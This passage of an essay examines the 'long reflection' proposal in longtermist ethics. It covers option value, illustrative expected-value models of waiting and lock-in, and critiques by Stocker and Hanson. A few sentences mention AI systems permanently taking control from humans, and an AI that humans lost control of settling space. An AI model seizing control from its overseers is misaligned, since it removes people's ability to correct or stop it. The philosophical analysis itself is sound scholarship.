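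Nuclear power raised the same issue because its waste stays dangerous for so long. In *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity*, Page compared discounting long-term costs like any other future costs with an approach to justice that concerns the opportunities each generation inherits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a trillion dollars of damage a thousand years from now counts as about 15 cents today, which is a good reason to doubt that discounting is the right tool.

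Bostrom's 2013 paper cites none of the economists or lawyers mentioned here. He may have taken the term "option value" from its general use in economics, but the resemblance does not show that these writers influenced him.

### What a wait is worth

The dam calculation also works for values. Suppose there are two sets of values, A and B, and people are 60% confident that A is right. The right values would lead to a future worth 100 and the wrong ones to a future worth 10. If people commit to A now, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10, or 64. If they wait until they are 90% confident in one of the two, the expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10, or 91. Waiting is better if it loses less than 27/91, or about 30%, of the future's value.

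The 90% is the chance that deliberation would lead people to favour the right values, whichever those are. People should not expect it to make them more confident in A, because if they did, they should already be more confident in it. They would end up favouring A 58% of the time and B 42% of the time. The whole gain comes from the 42%, when staying with A would be worth only about 23 and switching to B about 87. People who know that nothing could change their minds therefore gain nothing by waiting.

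Deliberation also has to be more reliable than the first guess.

| Chance that deliberation favours the right values | Expected value after waiting | Largest cost that waiting can justify |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 64 | none |
| 70% | 73 | 12% |
| 80% | 82 | 22% |
| 90% | 91 | 30% |
| 100% | 100 | 36% |

If deliberation is right only 60% of the time and it favours B, people end up thinking A and B are equally likely to be right. They have no reason to switch, so their centuries of argument haven't helped them choose.

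The main drawback of a long wait is the risk of a catastrophe before it ends. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, deliberation that is 70% reliable would justify waiting ten thousand years, but at 1 in 10,000 a year, even perfect moral knowledge would not justify waiting that long.

The case for waiting is weaker if the wrong values would still lead to a fairly good future. If that future were worth 70, perhaps because societies tend to correct their errors anyway, committing now would be worth 88 and waiting 97. The largest acceptable loss from waiting would fall from 30% to 9%.

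### Who decides when the wait is over

So far the people who deliberate are also the people who decide. Suppose instead that there is a probability s that the decision falls to others, who ignore what deliberation found and lock in the worse values. Even if waiting costs nothing, its expected value is now

91 × (1 − s) + 10 × s = 91 − 81s.

This is more than 64 only if s is below one third. If waiting also reduces the future's value by 10%, s must be below about 25%, and if it reduces it by 20%, below about 14%. A plan to wait therefore needs some protection against a seizure of power during the wait, even if nobody doubts the quality of the deliberation.

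The calculation favors early commitment by assuming that careful people hold power today. Suppose there is also a probability t that the people deciding now would lock in the worse values. Committing now is then worth 64 − 54t, and waiting is better if s is below 1/3 + 2t/3. If t is 30%, the limit on s rises to 53%. If the risk is the same now and later, waiting is always better in this model.

The disagreement should therefore be about whether power is likely to pass into worse hands. That question is hard to answer impartially, because anyone who wants to impose their own values soon can argue that waiting would let someone worse impose theirs. Rival factions can say this about each other. If they all act on it, the first to succeed will bring about what the others feared, by locking in values that nobody has examined.

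### Options in the worst worlds

Option value also appears in a different argument, that humanity should avoid extinction even if it is unsure whether its future will be good. Later people can stop if they find that the future is bad, but nobody can bring humanity back from extinction. This argument compares surviving with dying out, while the model above compares waiting with committing early. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a forum post that argues against this use of option value, complained that the title would make people think keeping options open is useless in general.

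The post objects that people in the very worst futures would be unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect, coordinate and stop. If they had both, it is hard to see why their world would be so terrible. The post mainly concerns s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and recommends that people devote some effort to preventing them. It does not recommend making extinction more likely.

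Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend efforts to prevent extinction in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, but they accept much of this objection. They use "option value" narrowly, for the value of letting later people decide not to settle space if settling it would be bad. The option is useful only if those people surpass us in values, understanding, or willingness to act on moral reasons against their economic interests. They might also need enough coordination to stop every group from setting out. A little progress on each would not help if it were too little for them to decide against settlement.

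In an example with invented numbers, you are equally likely, after ideal reflection, to care mainly about preventing suffering or to value creating happiness as well. The future is also equally likely to belong to indifferent people or to good people who share the values you would reach.

| What you would value after reflection | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
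| Mainly preventing suffering | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle space |
| Creating happiness as well | −5 | 100 |

Without the option, the average of the four cases is −3.75. With it, good people avoid the −10, and the average rises to −1.25. If the indifferent people also refrained whenever settlement was bad, the average would be 25. The option therefore brings less than a tenth of the improvement that reliably stopping would bring, because the largest loss occurs when people are indifferent and don't use the option.

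Brauner and Grosse-Holz also estimated an option value of 0.07 for a future whose worth is 90% likely to lie between −0.9 and 0.9. If the possible values followed a bell curve centred on zero, someone who could cancel every bad future would gain about 0.22, so their estimate implies real people would capture about a third of that gain. They consider it moderate and very dependent on moral and empirical views.

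Their account suggests that option value is higher for someone who is mainly unsure about ethics and trusts later people to be informed and conscientious, because those people can resolve the doubt. It is close to zero for someone who mainly fears that later people won't care about others. Option value doesn't require later people to share all your values. If you care about only one good and they care equally about three, they may still produce more of yours than you would, because they understand the world better. If they were ten times as effective, for instance, a third of their effort would produce over three times as much.

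Lukas Gloor, in a passage that the forum post reproduces, criticises people who think option value makes preventing extinction the top priority even for someone who gives only 1% to 20% credence to views that value creating happiness. He thinks their plan guarantees that people will act on a concern for suffering exactly when it is least necessary, because wise altruists are already in control. He expects most suffering to come from cases where events accidentally pass a point of no return. In another passage there, Anthony DiGiovanni gives two ways this could happen. People might settle space before reflecting enough, and the distances between them would then make it hard to coordinate on any moral priority. Or AI systems might permanently take control from humans.

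Gloor still grants that option value makes preventing extinction a good deal more important. Even after a long deliberation, people could still reduce some risk of suffering. They might also discover considerations that change how everyone should think about such risks. And if many people, after reflection, come to value creating happiness, the future would probably contain more of what is good on that view than it appears to now.

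Some commenters on the post doubted that deliberation would help even if humans stayed in control. One wrote that many people have horrifying values, such as a desire for retribution or for punishing outsiders, and that keeping options open works best when you are the one who will use them. He imagined a machine that cares only about paperclips and pauses for a long reflection on whether paperclips should be green or blue. The comparison exaggerates human narrowness, since people have changed their minds about slavery and cruelty to animals. But it shows that reflection can leave the worst assumption unquestioned.

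These objections are weaker against Bostrom's own argument than against the argument about extinction alone. He counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, so his advice to keep options open already includes avoiding one. His four conditions also rule out indifferent or malicious deciders. But the objections do show that the conditions describe success, and that survival alone does little to bring them about.

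### Futures worse than extinction

Maxipok counts extinction and a future full of torture as the same kind of failure, although the second could be far worse. Bostrom noted in 2013 that some theories recognise states much worse than death, and that he could have added a category of "hellish severity" to his classification of risks, but he chose not to explore it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that people working for a long happy future may succeed only in making it long, so their efforts also raise the chance of a long miserable one.

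This possibility changes how safe a wait has to be. In the model where waiting itself loses no value, the people who seize the decision lock in a future with a value of 10. The table shows how far the limit on s falls if they do something worse instead.

| Value of the future they lock in | Waiting is better than committing now if s is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 0, as bad as extinction | 30% |
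| −100 | 14% |
| −1,000 | 2.5% |
| −10,000 | 0.3% |

These limits again depend on careful people being in charge of any commitment made today. If hasty commitments were just as likely to produce the terrible future, waiting would still be better.

The table suggests a compromise in which people make a few early commitments aimed only at the worst outcomes, such as a durable ban on creating minds to torture them. If such a ban reliably turned a −1,000 future into one worth 10, the acceptable level of s would rise back from 2.5% to 33%, and nearly every other question would stay open. The ban would itself be a lock-in, but it would rule out something very few people expect to want after reflection. The forum post's writer added in a reply that even a bad lock-in may be better than the outcome it prevents.

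Brauner and Grosse-Holz offer a different reason to want humanity to survive, which applies even to people who care mainly about suffering. They think later people are much more likely to share our considered values, or to be indifferent to them, than to want the exact opposite. If humanity disappears, a species that evolves later, extraterrestrials, or an AI that humans lost control of might settle space instead, and might have less compassion than humans do.

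The universe may also already contain suffering that a humane civilization could relieve. As what they call wild guesses, they assume a 20% chance that such suffering exists, that people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving it, and that they would spend forty times as much on altruism as on its opposite. Humanity would then prevent up to twice as much suffering as it deliberately created. The calculation leaves out suffering that people cause through indifference, by assuming that these side effects cancel out. Factory farming suggests that they may not, since farmers did not develop it to hurt animals.

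### Coordination that closes options

Protecting a period of waiting from catastrophe or a seizure of power would probably take a lot of coordination. Bostrom thought that some future dangers might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. But he also warned that a world government able to watch everyone could become a permanent tyranny, and that warning applies here too. He extended it to any authority able to censor information it considers hazardous.

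Bostrom also worried about much weaker institutions. He wrote that people could exploit speculative fears to justify aggression, costly security bureaucracies, or limits on the civil liberties that keep societies "free and sane", and that this could easily increase existential risk on balance.

Suppose that without global monitoring there is a 20% chance of catastrophe during the wait, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 91, or about 73. Monitoring cuts the chance to 5%. If it had no other effect, the expected value would rise to 86. But if there is also a 25% chance that the monitors become a permanent regime and lock in the worse values, the expected value falls to 67, and humanity would be better off accepting the higher risk of catastrophe. In this example, monitoring is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent regime is below about 18%.

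Censorship could defeat the purpose of waiting even if the censors were honest and gave up power on time. People need to hear unpopular arguments to discover their own mistakes, and an official who suppresses dangerous ideas has to decide which ideas are dangerous before the deliberation is over. If the restrictions lowered the reliability of deliberation from 90% to 70%, the expected value with monitoring would be about 69, again less than without it. Blocking only instructions for making weapons would probably do little harm to moral inquiry, but also blocking criticism of the monitoring system would remove people's means of deciding to end it.

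## How the three arguments entered the long reflection proposal

Bostrom gave reasons to accept delay, to avoid irrevocable mistakes and to keep options open, but he never combined them into a plan or proposed a definite period of waiting. Between 2018 and 2022, MacAskill and Ord described the long reflection, a plan that relies on all three reasons.

### Four statements of the plan

In the January 2018 interview that Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill started from moral uncertainty and arrived at the long reflection. His example was Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet defended slavery because he thought some people could not have good things in life without it. MacAskill concluded that people today should put a high value on moral information and on keeping their options open. He saw this as one more reason to avoid extinction over the next few centuries,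 and to aim for a particular state of society.

During the long reflection, existential risk would be close to zero, and people would have far greater intelligence and technology than they have now. Perhaps ten billion of them would spend ten thousand years debating what is valuable, without settling the stars or committing civilization to any one form. MacAskill wanted to accept in advance only things that look good on almost any moral view, such as higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation.

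MacAskill did not mention Bostrom when he introduced the long reflection. Later in the interview, he noted that some people want to secure perhaps 10¹⁰⁰ future lives but dismiss the pursuit of infinite value as absurd, although the same reasoning seems to support it. One way out is to admit that nobody knows much about what is valuable. Preventing extinction is then worthwhile because it buys time for moral philosophy, which he called "a very different style of argument". Bostrom had counted future lives in *Astronomical Waste* and in 2013 had argued for buying time, and MacAskill introduced the long reflection with the second of these arguments.

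MacAskill made the link to *Astronomical Waste* explicit that September in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. He now suggested a period of perhaps a million years. The host, Lucas Perry, asked whether astronomical waste should affect how long humanity waits, and MacAskill answered that it was "definitely informing my view". He pointed out that stars will burn for another hundred trillion years, so a million years is very little time. It is one part in a hundred million of that span. Ord's later figures for receding galaxies would make the loss one part in 5,000, which is 20,000 times as much but still small.

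MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to discover, but he also thought it would be reckless in the meantime to tell obedient AI systems running the economy to work out what is right and then do it. He preferred AI systems that produce arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people keep the final judgement or hand it over very gradually.

In *The Precipice*, Ord made the long reflection the second of three phases, between reaching safety and achieving humanity's potential. He wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking each step that could lock in much of the future, such as genetically improving human biology or letting people adopt a great variety of new biological forms. The economist Robin Hanson quotes Ord's description of the long reflection at length and attacks it in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Overcoming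 Bias, 2021).

MacAskill returned to the idea in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to extracts in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical forum essay, he thought it would be worth spending many centuries on reflection before spreading across the stars. He relied less on a single worldwide debate and more on a variety of societies, with fairly free migration between them, because people's choices about where to live are some evidence of which societies are better. He also wanted to prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the others.

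| Statement | Length | Purpose | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's interview in Wiblin and Harris, 2018 | About 10,000 years | Learn what is valuable, and find a goal that people with different values can share | Settling space, or building civilization in one particular way |
| MacAskill to the Future of Life Institute, 2018 | Perhaps a million years | Learn where society ought to be heading | Handing moral decisions to AI |
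| Ord, 2020 | Centuries or more | Decide which future would best fulfil humanity's potential | Any step that could lock in much of the future |
| MacAskill, 2022 | Many centuries | Work out what the most flourishing society would be | Settling space, or letting one culture dominate |

The proposed lengths of the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands, and none is based on an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes. MacAskill's comparison with choosing a career shows that humanity has time to reflect for ten thousand years, but not that it needs that long.

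### What came from Bostrom

Of the three arguments, the claim that delay loses little has the best documented influence on the long reflection, because MacAskill confirmed the connection himself. But he used the claim for a different purpose than Bostrom, who accepted delay because it could make survival more likely. In the long reflection, humanity is already safe when the delay begins, so the delay is justified only if it improves the values that people later act on.

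Ord rejects haste on the same reasoning. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so he probably did not arrive at it independently.

Bostrom came closest to the long reflection in his 2013 call for continued deliberation while humanity avoids irrevocable mistakes. MacAskill's wish to lock in as little as possible and Ord's rule about irreversible steps are very similar. But the similarity doesn't prove that they got the idea from Bostrom, since anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously might reach the same advice. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which MichaelA quotes, credits the idea to MacAskill and to a 2018 piece by Lewis, and does not mention Bostrom in that paragraph. MichaelA lists Bostrom's concept of technological maturity as related to the long reflection, but not as its origin.

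MacAskill's idea of "moral option value" is also close to Bostrom's argument. Both thought that a later and wiser humanity should make the decisions, and both saw this as a reason to prevent extinction. Bostrom treated preserving options as a reason to follow Maxipok, while MacAskill and Ord made it the central aim of a whole era.

### What was new

Maxipok is a rule for setting priorities at any time. MacAskill and Ord turned it into a stage, existential security, that humanity completes before it starts to reflect. *What is existential security*, a forum post made up mainly of quotations from *The Precipice*, defines the term as a low total risk across all time, which is far more demanding than a low risk in any one year.

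In the longest version of the plan, the reflection lasts a million years, and it would lose less than 1% of its expected value only if the yearly risk were below about 1 in 100 million. Humanity's survival so far is compatible with a natural risk of 1 in a million a year, and at that rate the chance of lasting a million years is only 37%. People would therefore have to protect themselves from most natural dangers as well as from each other.

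The long reflection proposal also added a process. Bostrom listed conditions that a wise humanity would meet, such as insight and coordination, but he did not describe an institution or a worldwide debate. MacAskill imagined billions of people working on one research project, and later many societies learning from one another.

He also hoped that well-informed people with so much time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they did not, he would become more doubtful that one exists. In the podcast he added that the best possible universe is plausibly far better than others that are extremely good, and that small differences in moral theory could lead people to build very different things. For example, a future that satisfies as many preferences as possible might look nothing like one that contains as much pleasure as possible.

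Maxipok treats both futures as OK if each achieves a good share of the possible value. But if the best future is as extreme as MacAskill suspects, nearly every mistaken theory leads to a flawed realization, and Maxipok also gives people a strong reason to find the right theory. The case for such a long reflection therefore depends heavily on a claim about value that nobody knows how to test, as the debate over Dichotomy showed.

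### Who deliberates

Ord writes about what humanity would do if it were a single coherent agent. This is useful for describing a plan, but it leaves open whose views count. MacAskill illustrated why that matters by saying that a few hundred years ago, people in power who asked what society wanted would have meant what white men wanted. A reflection organised on those terms could have lasted ten thousand years without hearing from most of the people it affected.

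His 2022 version has a similar problem with migration. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* describes two societies, one that raises many children and another that raises none but is slightly more pleasant to live in. The children grow up and move to the childless society. Anyone who judges by migration will conclude that the childless society is better, although it could not exist without the other.

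The essay also describes a conflict between migration and the limits on power. MacAskill suggested that, to prevent domination, international rules might stop any one country from becoming too populous. But a country that attracts enough people to reach the limit has to turn others away, and migration then no longer shows where people want to live.

The main concern in the essay is that a pause would make people worse at thinking. Tribes that lose touch with reality go hungry, and firms that misunderstand their customers lose money. Without such pressures, ideas might spread because they are enjoyable to believe or because they help people win arguments over resources. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and moral debate could become propaganda in that contest.

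This criticism depends on reading the long reflection as a period without growth, which the essay concedes is only one interpretation. MacAskill's 2018 version begins with far more advanced technology than people have today. Ord had also considered how false ideas spread, and argued that the more a society encourages rigorous debate, the more an idea's truth helps it succeed. It is still unclear whether a culture of debate could survive for centuries without outside pressure.

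A commenter on the essay argued that many people become committed altruists because they see terrible problems that need solving now. During a long reflection, the worst problems would already be over or on hold, so fewer people might form such values. The commenter thought this was neither good nor bad in itself, but it means that a safe and comfortable world is not a neutral place to find out what people value.

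### How it ends

Ord's version has no single end date, since people would approve each irreversible step when they were confident enough about it. MacAskill hoped that moral views would converge but thought people were unlikely ever to become certain of one. He suggested that in that case they might compromise, for instance by dividing resources among moral views in proportion to how likely each seems.

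Suppose, as before, that people are 60% confident in values A and 40% confident in values B, and that the right values are worth 100 and the wrong ones 10. Committing everything to A has an expected value of 64 but could yield only 10. Splitting the resources 60 to 40 has a lower expected value, about 57, but guarantees at least 46. People with the same moral confidence who disagree about how much risk to accept would therefore disagree about the compromise.

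MacAskill also considered giving ten billion people equal shares of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. His figure assumes ten trillion galaxies, but Ord calculates that only 20 billion are still within reach, which would give each person two. MacAskill thought the outcome would be pretty good, but that if there is a correct answer about what to do with the galaxies, many of the owners might miss it.

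The delay argument suggests ending the reflection when another century of debate would improve the future by less than the delay would lose. If the yearly risk is 1 in a million, a century's delay would lose about 0.01% of the future's value. But people could not measure whether their values had improved by that much, and those who enjoyed the debate would tend to overestimate the improvement. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker wondered why anyone in a successful philosophical project of ten thousand years would want it to stop.

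He also doubted that there is a final answer to find. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he argued that real goods can be incompatible. For example, no society could have combined all the virtues of Athens, where citizens had broad political participation, with those of Sparta, which imposed military discipline. If so, more time may clarify the choice between such goods, but people may still have to make it.

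### Why the powerful would wait

Bostrom addressed *Astronomical Waste* to utilitarians, and Maxipok to people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole. Neither gives a ruler or company that cares mainly about its own interests any reason to hold back. Stocker makes this a central objection to the long reflection. Some 500 generations would have to give up gains for the sake of distant descendants during a ten-thousand-year reflection, and whoever settled the galaxy first might gain more than they would from waiting.

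He adds that if everyone knows that breaking the pause is selfishly rational, nobody will expect the pause to last, which makes breaking it even more attractive. Suppose that ten powers can send out settlers. Each gets 10 if all of them wait to the end, 8 if it breaks the pause now, and 1 if another power breaks it first. Waiting is then better only if there is at least a 78% chance that the other nine will all hold back, which requires each of them to be about 97% likely to hold back for the whole period. Over ten thousand years, this allows each power only about a 0.03% chance of defecting per century.

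Stocker concludes that everybody would put the chance of completing the reflection at zero. That conclusion is too strong in this example, because powers that trusted each other enough would prefer to wait. It would be right if breaking the pause brought a power 15 instead of 8, since each power would then do better by leaving even if it expected all the others to stay.

MacAskill told Perry that he thought the plan was "very unlikely" to play out that way, though he believed people could raise the chance. He said it would be very promising if the political leaders of the United States, China and Russia all came to see the importance of a long reflection, and he mentioned the eradication of smallpox as a case of remarkable international cooperation. But hardly anyone stood to gain from the survival of smallpox, whereas a ban on settling space would require powerful groups to give up something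 they wanted.

Stocker considers whether computers could make the wait short enough to avoid the problem. A planet-sized computer running at 10⁴² operations per second could repeat all human thought to date, about 10³⁶ operations, a million times every second, and finish a long reflection in days. He replies that people would still have to build it, and could make an irreversible mistake on the way. They would also have to decide whether to trust its conclusions, which again raises MacAskill's worry about letting AI decide what is right.

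### Hanson's objection

Stocker had argued that humanity could not reach the starting point of the long reflection without making irreversible choices. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single dominant power, and whether to create one is the kind of question the reflection is supposed to settle. Human enhancement raises the same difficulty. MacAskill's plan begins with people who are far more intelligent, while Ord lists genetic improvement among the steps that should wait.

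Ord expected existential security to need only a few binding international rules to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone, and he warned that a single world state could lock in bad values. Hanson replied that such rules might be enough to prevent a few exceptional disasters but would fall far short of what the long reflection needs.

Hanson argues that many small local choices are correlated because people influence each other and respond to the same conditions. Within a few decades, these choices add up to changes so broad that they are extremely hard to undo, even if reversal is possible in principle. This can happen without anyone launching a spaceship or taking over the world. Plausible examples are the spread of cities and the spread of cars, though Hanson doesn't give them.

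Preventing all such change for centuries would require coordination "vastly stronger and more intrusive" than preventing nuclear war or pandemics would. Hanson thinks this would amount to world government. He adds that the pause would change people, who would get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as proper. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going, and the regime might last forever.

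Vetoes could prolong the reflection long after nearly everyone wanted it to stop. Suppose that 100 groups each have a veto, and that at any vote each group independently has a 95% chance of wanting to end the reflection. They would all agree only 0.6% of the time, so with one vote per century, the reflection would continue for about 17,000 years on average. If the same groups objected every time, it would never end. Majority voting would avoid this, but it would let 51% of people impose an irreversible choice on the other 49%.

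In the earlier calculation about who controls the decision after a wait, waiting was better only if the chance of a bad lock-in was below one third. A permanent pause is also a form of lock-in. If a static world of debate is worth about as little as rule by the wrong values, then waiting is better only if the combined chance of a seizure of power and a reflection that never ends is below one third.

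People in a long reflection would have immense technological power and would have to refrain from using much of it. A defender of the plan can reply that static societies are normal, since technology and customs changed slowly for most of history, but those societies mostly lacked the means to change faster.

A better reply is that the alternative to a controlled pause may be worse. If competition would otherwise eliminate most of what people value, as in Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, even a stagnant world of philosophers could be an improvement. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton might prevent that outcome, but he also feared that a world government could become a permanent tyranny. Hanson's objection is therefore to a problem that Bostrom had already found in his own proposals.

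Ord asks people to wait only before bold steps that could lock in much of the future. They could still change their cities, laws and customs as usual. Hanson accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to give people longer to think about especially important actions. This puts him closer to Ord than the title of his post suggests, but they still disagree about duration. A ban on settling other stars would not require officials to control everyday life, but for centuries at least they would have to stop every group able to launch a ship, and a single successful launch could be impossible to recall.
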